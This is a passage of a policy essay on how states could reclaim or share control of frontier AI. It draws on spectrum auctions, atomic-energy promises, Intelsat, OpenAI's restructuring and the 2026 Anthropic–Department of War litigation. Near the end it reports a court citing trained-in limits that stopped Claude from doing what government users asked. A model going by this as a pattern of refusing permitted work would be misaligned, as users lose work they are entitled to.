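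| Training code and records of experiments | Repeating the training and avoiding known mistakes | The code may depend on the developer's own systems |
| Training data | Building a successor | Some data belong to other people or contain private information |
| Future versions | Keeping up with the developer | The developer can delay a release or keep a model for its own use |
| Help from staff | Solving problems that nobody wrote down | A court can order attendance more easily than effort |

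A licence for weights is far more useful at first than a licence for a patent. Winthrop had Bayer's patents and machines but still could not make the drugs, whereas a competent team with the weights, the software and enough chips could probably run the model within days. The model might also supply some of the missing know-how, for example by explaining the training code. Nobody has tested how far such help would replace the people who built the model.

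That advantage would fade quickly. If a developer releases a better model every four months and a licensing case takes eighteen months, an order covering only the model that led to the case would leave the licensee four models behind when it starts. A slow start mattered less for American chemists, who spent most of a decade learning to make German dyes, because the dyes were still worth making at the end of it.

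The order could instead cover every new model two months after its release. The licensee would be one model behind half the time and level with the developer the other half. But the developer would have only two months to profit from each model before rivals could sell it too. Bell could give away its old patents and still earn a regulated return on its telephone business, while an AI developer would need a substantial fee to keep investing. In a hypothetical case where a model costs $5 billion to develop and four licensees split the cost equally with the developer, each of the five would pay $1 billion, which only governments and very rich companies could afford.

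The fee could also encourage the developer to teach the licensee. If it depended on how well the licensee's copy worked, or on whether the licensee could train a successor, the developer would lose money by sending its least useful engineers. Aramco's former owners had a similar reason to keep helping Saudi Arabia. A flat fee would let the developer do the minimum, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it was holding anything back.

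A government might prefer to order the developer to give licensees access through its own servers, without handing over the weights. This would be safer, because someone could steal any extra copy of the weights or strip out its safeguards. It would also keep licensees up to date and spare them the cost of buying chips. But the developer could still alter the model's behaviour for every licensee at once. Only a licence for the weights would transfer some control, and the developer would still have as much control over its own copy as before.

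Official proposals for compulsory access have so far concerned the materials and markets around AI models. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on other people's copyrighted works in return for royalties. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with rivals and let competing AI services use the Android features available to its own Gemini. Like the American order on Google's search data, these measures could help competitors build and distribute their products, but they would not give competitors Gemini's weights or any say in its training.

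## Spectrum reallocation: paying holders to give up what the state granted

Radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts and mobile data, is probably the easiest asset for a state to redistribute after it has been allocated. The state creates the right to use a frequency by issuing a licence for a particular place, power level and fixed term. The holder cannot take the frequency abroad, and it works just as well for a new user, who does not need the previous holder's engineers.

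Even so, the US government needed ten years and about $10 billion in payments to move one band from television to mobile phones. The fixed term was less help than it might seem, because American licence holders generally expect renewal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages commercial spectrum, paid for the licences, although Next TV's *FCC Station Repack Closes (Sort of) With Group Hug* reports that a senior FCC official had privately suggested simply reclaiming them if broadcasters gave up too little.

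### The incentive auction, step by step

The FCC proposed the auction in its 2010 National Broadband Plan. More than 8,400 television stations each held a 6-megahertz (MHz) block of spectrum, but only about a tenth of households with a television still relied on broadcasts. Congress authorised the auction in 2012, but technical and legal problems delayed its start until March 2016.

In the first half, the reverse auction, the FCC offered stations a high price to give up their licences and lowered it round by round. A station could drop out at any point and stay on the air. Each time one did, software checked whether the channels set aside for television still had room for each remaining station. If a station no longer fitted, the FCC bought its licence at the price then on offer.

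In the second half, the forward auction, mobile carriers bid for the frequencies that these purchases would free. If their bids did not cover the stations' price and the FCC's other costs, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it wanted and ran both halves again. The FCC needed four attempts (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025, *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*).

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Price the stations demanded | Amount the carriers offered |
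|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Bidding for specific frequencies later brought the total to $19.8 billion, according to TV Technology's *That's All Folks*. The Treasury kept more than $7 billion. Carriers received 70 of the 84 MHz, and the FCC left the other 14 for wireless microphones and devices that need no licence (TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*).

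The FCC then had to "repack" the remaining stations so that the freed frequencies formed one continuous block across the country. It moved 987 stations to new channels in 39 months and finished on 13 July 2020 (TV Technology's *FCC Announces Repack Complete, Spectrum Open for Wireless*). The FCC put the cost of the moves at $2.2 billion.

Most sellers gave up little of their business. Next TV reported that only 41 of the 175 selling stations closed, and that most of the others arranged to share a channel with another station. An AI developer that sold some of its electricity supply might also carry on with less, but one that sold control over its model would give up the centre of its business.

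The auction paid for itself because carriers valued the frequencies more than broadcasters did. With AI, the current developers may well be the highest bidders. A voluntary auction would then leave control with them, and a government that wanted to give control to the public would have to outbid them with tax money.

### Holdout

Spectrum also shows how a few owners can block a transfer that nearly everyone would gain from. Suppose a carrier could earn 100 from a block of frequencies occupied by ten stations, each worth 5 to its owner. The carrier could buy all ten for 50 and gain 50. But it cannot use the block until the last station leaves. Once it has paid nine owners 5 each, it would still be better off paying the tenth 90 than abandoning the project, because it has already spent the 45. Every owner therefore wants to sell last, and a carrier that foresees this may never start buying.

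Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang explain in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses to Encourage Innovation and Investment* that the 2012 law weakened this tactic by allowing the FCC to move an unwilling station to another channel. If the move costs 2 in the example, nobody has a reason to pay the tenth owner more than 2 to leave. The FCC still needed many stations to sell, but it seldom needed any particular station to do so.

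An owner of several stations could still raise the price. Doraszelski and colleagues illustrate this with three stations and one remaining channel. Firm 1 owns two stations, worth 100 and 300 to it as broadcasters, and Firm 2 owns the third, worth 500. The FCC starts at a price of 900 and lowers it.

If both firms bid honestly, Firm 2 drops out at 500 and takes the channel. The FCC buys Firm 1's two stations for 500 each, 1,000 in all, and Firm 1 makes a profit of 600. But if Firm 1 withdraws its 300 station at the start, that station takes the only channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two at 900 each. It pays 1,800 for the same amount of spectrum, and Firm 1's profit rises to 800. The wrong station also stays on the air, the one worth 300 instead of the one worth 500.

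In simulations with estimated values for all the eligible stations, withholding raised total payments by 13.5% for the 84 MHz the FCC eventually cleared and by 42.4% for its original target of 126 MHz. The simulations substantially underpredicted what the FCC paid. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two simplifications, and think they have probably understated the effect of withholding.

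Private equity firms bought stations after the FCC announced its plans, often several in one city. They sold 40% of these stations in the auction and another 54% soon afterwards. A long public debate about buying out AI developers or data centres would give investors the same opportunity. In the simulations, a rule that stopped owners from withdrawing only the stations unlikely to earn much from the auction would have removed 71% to 89% of the extra cost, but the FCC would have had to adopt it before bidding began.

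The FCC had 2,194 eligible stations to choose from. A government trying to buy control of frontier AI would have only a handful of developers to buy from, and buying out all but one could leave the remaining developer with less competition.

### The C-band: buying speed

Satellite companies used the C-band, from 3.7 to 4.2 GHz, mainly to deliver programmes to television and radio stations. In 2020 the FCC ordered them to move into the upper part of the band so that it could auction the lower 280 MHz to mobile carriers. It set a final deadline of December 2025, but offered $9.7 billion in extra payments to companies that met earlier deadlines in 2021 and 2023. The carriers that won the new licences had to pay this on top of the cost of moving. Intelsat qualified for $4.87 billion and SES for $3.97 billion, according to *FCC issues C-band order* (Forrester, 2020).

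All five eligible companies accepted and met both early deadlines, so they finished two years before the final deadline. *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), the FCC's order for the rest of the band, explains the basis for the payments. The FCC had estimated what carriers would willingly pay for earlier access if none of them could leave the others to pay and no satellite company held out for more money.

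The arrangement left out the airlines. Aircraft measure their height above the ground with radio altimeters, which work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. The FCC had decided that a 220 MHz gap would protect them (Fierce Network's *Verizon, AT&T navigate C-band chaos in 2022*). Weeks before the carriers were due to switch on their networks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned of possible interference. On 4 January 2022 the White House announced that AT&T and Verizon would wait another two weeks, reduce their signal power and keep transmitters near up to 50 airports switched off, according to Airlines for America's *5G Timeline* (2022).

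Fortune (2022) reported that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said he and the aviation industry had raised the problem as early as 2018 and the FCC had ignored them. The wireless carriers thought the danger was exaggerated. Baker (2022), testifying for the wireless industry, said that foreign networks using the same frequencies had reported no incidents. By 28 January the FAA had cleared 90% of the US commercial fleet to land in low visibility near the new transmitters, while the carriers' temporary limits were in force. This suggests that officials could have settled much of the dispute by testing altimeters before the auction. ITIF's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023) blames poor coordination between the FCC and the FAA.

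Airlines held no licence in the band, so the reallocation did not require their consent. Similarly, a transfer of model weights would not require the consent of the people harmed if those weights were later stolen.

### Paying again for the upper C-band

In July 2025 Congress gave the FCC two years to auction at least 100 MHz of the upper C-band, where the satellite services had just moved. The FCC decided in July 2026 to sell 160 MHz. Bidding will start on 27 April 2027, according to *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026), and most of the country could have service on the new frequencies from 31 December 2030.

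SES and Eutelsat said that clearing the band could take up to ten years without extra payments. The FCC didn't accept that figure, but it assumed that they would finish in December 2032 without them. At the 8.5% annual discount rate it used, spectrum worth 100 on that date is worth about 118 if it becomes available two years earlier. The FCC applied this reasoning to the whole band, estimated that carriers would gain $6.3 billion from faster clearance, and offered the satellite companies that amount. By the FCC's figures, the satellite companies will therefore receive the carriers' entire gain, though the public will also benefit from earlier service.

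The FCC based each company's share of the $6.3 billion on the value of the spectrum that carriers could not use if that company alone failed to clear its ground stations in time. The state is therefore paying for holdout power, at a price it sets. SES, which has since bought Intelsat, will receive 89%, or about $5.6 billion, in two instalments (Advanced Television's *FCC explains C-band incentives* (2026)). A company that misses the final deadline loses its second instalment and any further repayment of its costs.

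This time the plan includes the airlines. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) sets standards for more resistant altimeters, and US airlines must install them by 30 December 2030, the day before the new networks can start. A replacement altimeter for an aeroplane costs $80,000 to $120,000, including installation (AVweb's *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines*). Wireless carriers that win licences will fund rebates totalling $3.83 billion to $5.71 billion. The FCC had never before made auction winners compensate users of a neighbouring band.

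With the $4.33 billion that the satellite companies expect to spend on moving, the total is $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion. The FCC expects the auction to raise much more. But bidders will presumably offer less because they have to pay these charges, so the public will bear part of the cost through lower auction revenue.

### Licences that lapse a little each year

The FCC has had to pay so much partly because the old licences gave their holders a strong position and set no price for giving them up. Milgrom and colleagues propose a "depreciating licence" that would set this price from the start. The licence never expires, but each year the holder must declare its value, pay 10% of that value as a fee, and sell to anyone who offers the declared price. In effect, a tenth of the right returns to the state every year, and the holder has to buy it back.

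Suppose a licence is worth 100 to its holder, who declares that value and pays 10 a year. A newcomer who could earn 150 from it can buy it for 100 straight away. Under an ordinary licence, the holder could refuse or demand nearly 150.

The holder could declare 150 to capture more of the newcomer's gain, but would pay 15 every year, whether or not a buyer appeared. Declaring 60 would cut the fee to 6 but let anyone take a licence worth 100 for 60. Near the true value, adding 10 to the declared price costs 1 a year and brings in an extra 10 if somebody buys. Exaggerating is therefore profitable only if the chance of a sale that year is more than 10%.

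Milgrom and colleagues also describe a version closer to the FCC's current practice, with an auction every three years. By each auction, 30% of the holder's right has lapsed. If the winning bid is 200, a holder who loses receives 140 and the state keeps 60, while a holder who wins pays 60 to keep the frequency. By the same logic, a government that wanted the frequency back for public use would owe the holder 140 instead of 200, and the holder could not refuse to sell.

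The state collects less at the outset, because bidders will pay less for a right that lapses. Holders also have less reason to invest, since improvements that raise the licence's value also raise the fee. Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, argue that the design still balances investment against reallocation better than existing licences do. Milgrom and colleagues had suggested the design for the 3.5 GHz band, but in 2018 the FCC chose ten-year renewable licences instead.

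A more serious weakness for AI is that the proposal moves a right to whoever will pay most for it. A rich developer could buy out smaller ones, which would concentrate control further. To spread control, a government would have to limit how much one company could hold, or reserve the lapsed share for other users.

### Which AI rights resemble licences

AI developers already need official permission for some of what they use, and a government could attach an expiry date or a buy-back price to any new permissions it grants, but much of the rest requires no permission.

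| What the developer holds | Is it like a licence? | What the state could reclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre permit | Partly. Building permission is usually granted once, but some operating permits need renewal | Influence over expansion and renewals |
| Power connection | Partly. A utility supplies it under contract, often with a regulator's oversight | Electricity for other users, if the contract allows it |
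| Export licence for chips | Yes, until the chips are delivered | Future shipments, but not chips already abroad |
| Licence to train large models | It would be, if a government introduced one | Permission to train the next model |
| Model weights and know-how | No | Nothing through expiry alone |

A power connection may be the most practical place to start, because a large data centre cannot run without one. Suppose a new contract for 1,000 megawatts required the developer to return 100 megawatts to a public pool each year. After five years the state could assign half the supply to a university consortium or a rival developer, or sell it back to the original developer. The recipient would still need chips, which the original developer or its landlord would own. The clause would also have to be in the contract before construction. If a government imposed it on a working data centre, the owner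 would probably demand compensation, and the state would again have to buy out an established holder.

A licence to train would come closer to controlling AI, since officials could set conditions on what a developer trains and for how long. Bills that would require approval before a model's release apply later, when the weights already exist. But unless a training licence also covered inference, a developer could let it lapse and keep selling access to its last model for as long as customers wanted it.

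## Promises to share control later, and whether they were kept

Outsiders can ask the builders of a technology to promise to share control of it later, instead of seizing control or paying for it. The commitment problem is a reason to doubt such promises, since the builders may have little to fear from anyone by the time they have to keep them. Governments made such promises about atomic energy and communications satellites. OpenAI promised to limit its investors' returns and to keep a nonprofit board in charge.

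### Atomic energy: twelve years without the promised help

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but during the Second World War it moved most of that work to North America and joined the American project, relying on written assurances that it would share in the results. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 promised a full exchange of scientific information, but left the sharing of information about the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. It also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

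Winston Churchill obtained better terms a year later. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* shows that they also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek international control.

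Roosevelt died in April 1945, and few other American officials knew about the Hyde Park memorandum. That November President Harry Truman signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada, but the signatories soon disagreed about what it meant. When Britain asked for help with a plutonium plant, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant more, according to Arneson's internal State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

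The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 (the McMahon Act) ended most exchange of atomic information with other countries. Congress had not seen the wartime agreements when it passed the act. Churchill later said that the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had told him there would have been no such act if senators had known about them.

Britain still had some leverage, because under a temporary arrangement it received half of all new uranium ore. By late 1947 it had far more than it needed, while the American programme was short of ore. In January 1948 Britain agreed to terms that gave the United States most of the ore. In return it received another loosely worded promise, this time of information in nine subject areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that this was less than the British wanted.

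Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the US Congress changed the law so that the American government could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Only Britain met that condition, and the two countries signed an agreement in July. Britain therefore regained American help after showing that it could build the weapons without it. The British bombs were not the only reason for the change, since the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on scientific allies.

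The United States also offered to share control of atomic energy with the world. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines. No member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

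The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs before settling the controls, which meant the United States would have had to disarm and trust a closed country to admit inspectors later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors first and trust the Americans to disarm later. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, so nobody can know whether the Americans would have disarmed as promised. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

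### Intelsat: a majority with an end date

The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a worldwide system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the country brought in partners. The US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and expected AT&T to serve only rich countries if left to itself. It also needed other governments to accept ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies through an international body where each country had one vote.

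In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat under explicitly temporary agreements. Votes depended on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic, which gave the United States a majority. But the most important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the Americans needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions required only another 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay a budget or a launch but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

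| | Temporary agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the country used the system |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, a private American company set up by Congress | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through a set procedure |

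The 1964 agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, and it opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, delegates settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The original target was January 1970, so the United States gave up its majority about three years later than planned.

Europe had little bargaining power in 1964. Its governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. Everyone expected this gap to narrow, and the American negotiators knew that they would have to concede more later, so they tried to make the temporary period last as long as possible. By the time the talks on permanent terms began, the United States had obtained most of what it wanted. It had chosen a type of satellite that suited poor countries and its own military, and Intelsat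 had achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States therefore had relatively little to lose by keeping its promise.

Forethought's proposed interim AGI project would include a similar duty to renegotiate, but Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to trade away future influence if its lead were growing. America's allies have leverage now because nobody can currently replace TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands in the chip supply chain. Forethought notes that this could change once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. If the renegotiation came after that, the allies would have little to bargain with, like Britain in 1946.

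### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it created a commercial arm in 2019, it announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and that the nonprofit would receive everything above that. It expected to set lower limits for later investors.

The limit was generous even at the start. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the limit applied. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, journalists reported in 2023 that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, although OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would pass 200 times within four years and 600 times within ten.

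In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would end its nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests, would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health, education and science. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, recent investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, which gave it a financial reason to hurry. The nonprofit's intended beneficiaries had never had a contract protecting their interests, as these investors did.

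Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes that decision to pressure from the two officials. OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025, after both had agreed not to object.

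The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation will also receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27% (Fortune, 2025), and employees and other investors owned the rest. The company no longer limits investors' returns.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a hypothetical example that leaves out the extra shares and any stake the nonprofit already held, investors had put in $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount.

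| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's part under the limit | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

Under the new terms, the foundation does better if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the promise was made for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profits. His claim is hard to check because OpenAI has not disclosed the limits on profits it agreed with each investor.

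The nonprofit kept more of its control than of its claim on extreme profits. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

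Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that had campaigned against the original plan, calls the restructuring a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but a downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier authority over management. Other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had once committed to having the nonprofit govern AGI, but it dropped that commitment in the reorganisation.

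Elon Musk, an early donor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 after two hours because he had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Donors who wait to see whether an organisation keeps its promise can evidently lose the chance to enforce it. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because the jury had settled a question of fact on substantial evidence (Fortune, 2026).

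In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), and in July it appointed the chief executives of two banks to its boards. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, with only observer status at the company. This appears to meet a condition that at least two of the foundation's directors stay off the company's board.

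The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation had owned its new stake for only two months by then, so the small grants are weak evidence of how it will use the money.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

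The nonprofit had already tried once to use its formal powers. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal authority to do so.

Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

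OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it also needed hundreds of employees to stay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft after a fairly short interruption. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no staff.

A better-prepared board might have won. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, warned Microsoft only minutes before dismissing Altman and went through two temporary chief executives in three days. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Employees might have been less united if the board had accused Altman of something specific and dangerous, but they would still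 have had the shares to sell and the offer from Microsoft.

The episode also set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. An attempt to use the nonprofit's power thus led to a plan to end that power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's remaining control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal was arguably an attempt to impose them, and its failure supports Weissman's view more strongly than inaction would have.

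Anthropic relies on a similar separation of powers. A trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint four of its seven directors, while the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Stokel-Walker quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Even if the trustees have good character, the directors they appoint would need the staff to accept their decision in a dispute like OpenAI's.

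### The Windfall Clause: a promise nobody has made

An AI company that signed the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would pay nothing in ordinary years. If its profits passed a set fraction of world economic output, it would donate a share of them that rose as profits grew.

For example, suppose world output is $100 trillion. Under a clause, a company might owe nothing on the first $100 billion of its annual profit, 1% on the part between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% on the part between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on the second part and $200 billion on the third, for a total of $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

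Such a clause is cheap to sign early. If a company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, and otherwise expects to stay below the threshold, the promise's expected cost for that year is $209 million. The company may gain more than that in goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

The size of the payment also makes the clause hard to enforce. A company that owed $209 billion a year could afford to spend heavily on avoiding it. It could move its profits to an affiliate that had never signed, or spend them on more chips so they never appeared as profit. It could also ask for new terms, as OpenAI did. A contract that named a recipient who could sue would help, but only if courts could still make the company pay.

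No frontier developer is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause, which would share only income, not control. OpenAI's limit on returns came closest, but OpenAI abandoned it before the nonprofit had received any excess profits. An immediate transfer of shares, such as the stake OpenAI discussed giving the US government in 2026, would be harder to undo than a promise.

### What separated kept promises from broken ones

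| Promise | Leverage at the time of delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyde Park, 1944 | Britain had some uranium ore, and later its own bombs | Broken in 1946; cooperation resumed in 1958 |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Europe's technology was catching up | Kept, about three years late |
| OpenAI's limit on returns, 2019 | Two attorneys general could contest the reorganisation | Replaced by a 26% stake |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI, 2019 | In 2023 the staff could leave; in 2025 the attorneys general could object | Dismissal reversed; reduced powers kept |

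The Intelsat promise held mainly because the countries waiting for it were growing stronger. Britain's position weakened once the war had ended and the Americans no longer needed its scientists. The attorneys general had no technology of their own, but they could have taken OpenAI to court when it wanted to finish its reorganisation, and they used that leverage to obtain written powers. Their leverage is probably weaker now that the transaction is complete, although they can still sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements.

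Clear wording also helped, because it made a broken promise easier to recognise. Truman could refuse what Britain had asked for and still claim to be honouring "full and effective cooperation", but nobody could argue that 50.5% of the votes was the same as 40%. Secrecy also hurt Britain, because Congress could hardly respect a promise it had never seen. Even when a promise is clear and public, someone must be able to act if it is broken. OpenAI's limit was both public and numerical, and OpenAI still dropped it.

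These are only a few cases, and several explanations fit each. The United States may have honoured the Intelsat agreements largely because satellites had become less important to it by 1971. A company or state with a growing lead in AI would have to give up more each year to keep its promise to share control.

Anyone who accepts a promise to share control later should try to hold on to something the developer will still need. Britain could have released its uranium in stages, as plant designs arrived. A government could make its approval of a new data centre or a stock market listing depend on the voting rights a developer had already handed over. This works only while the developer needs approvals or outside money, so the government would have to schedule the transfers before that need ends.

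## Government attempts to direct or part-own AI companies

In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, drop two limits on how the military could use its AI. Anthropic refused, even though the government was a large customer, could put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, and claimed emergency powers over industry.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

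US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

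According to the court record in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), the Department asked in autumn 2025 for a new clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of its others. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do.

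On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Or he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

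Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave heavy users such as the Department six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

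Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

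The final rulings also favored opposite sides. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the supply-chain law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
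| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Designation under a defence procurement law (section 3252), 3 March | Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 3 March | Department contracts with Anthropic, and contractors' use of Claude on the Department's work | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

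Differences between the laws explain some of this. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 Act covers "any person". But the judges also interpreted the same events differently.

Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Department is running it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Department and its cloud providers test it first. By the summer the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and was arguing instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

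The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to the limits that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use when talking to a software supplier, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Department that he had no objection.

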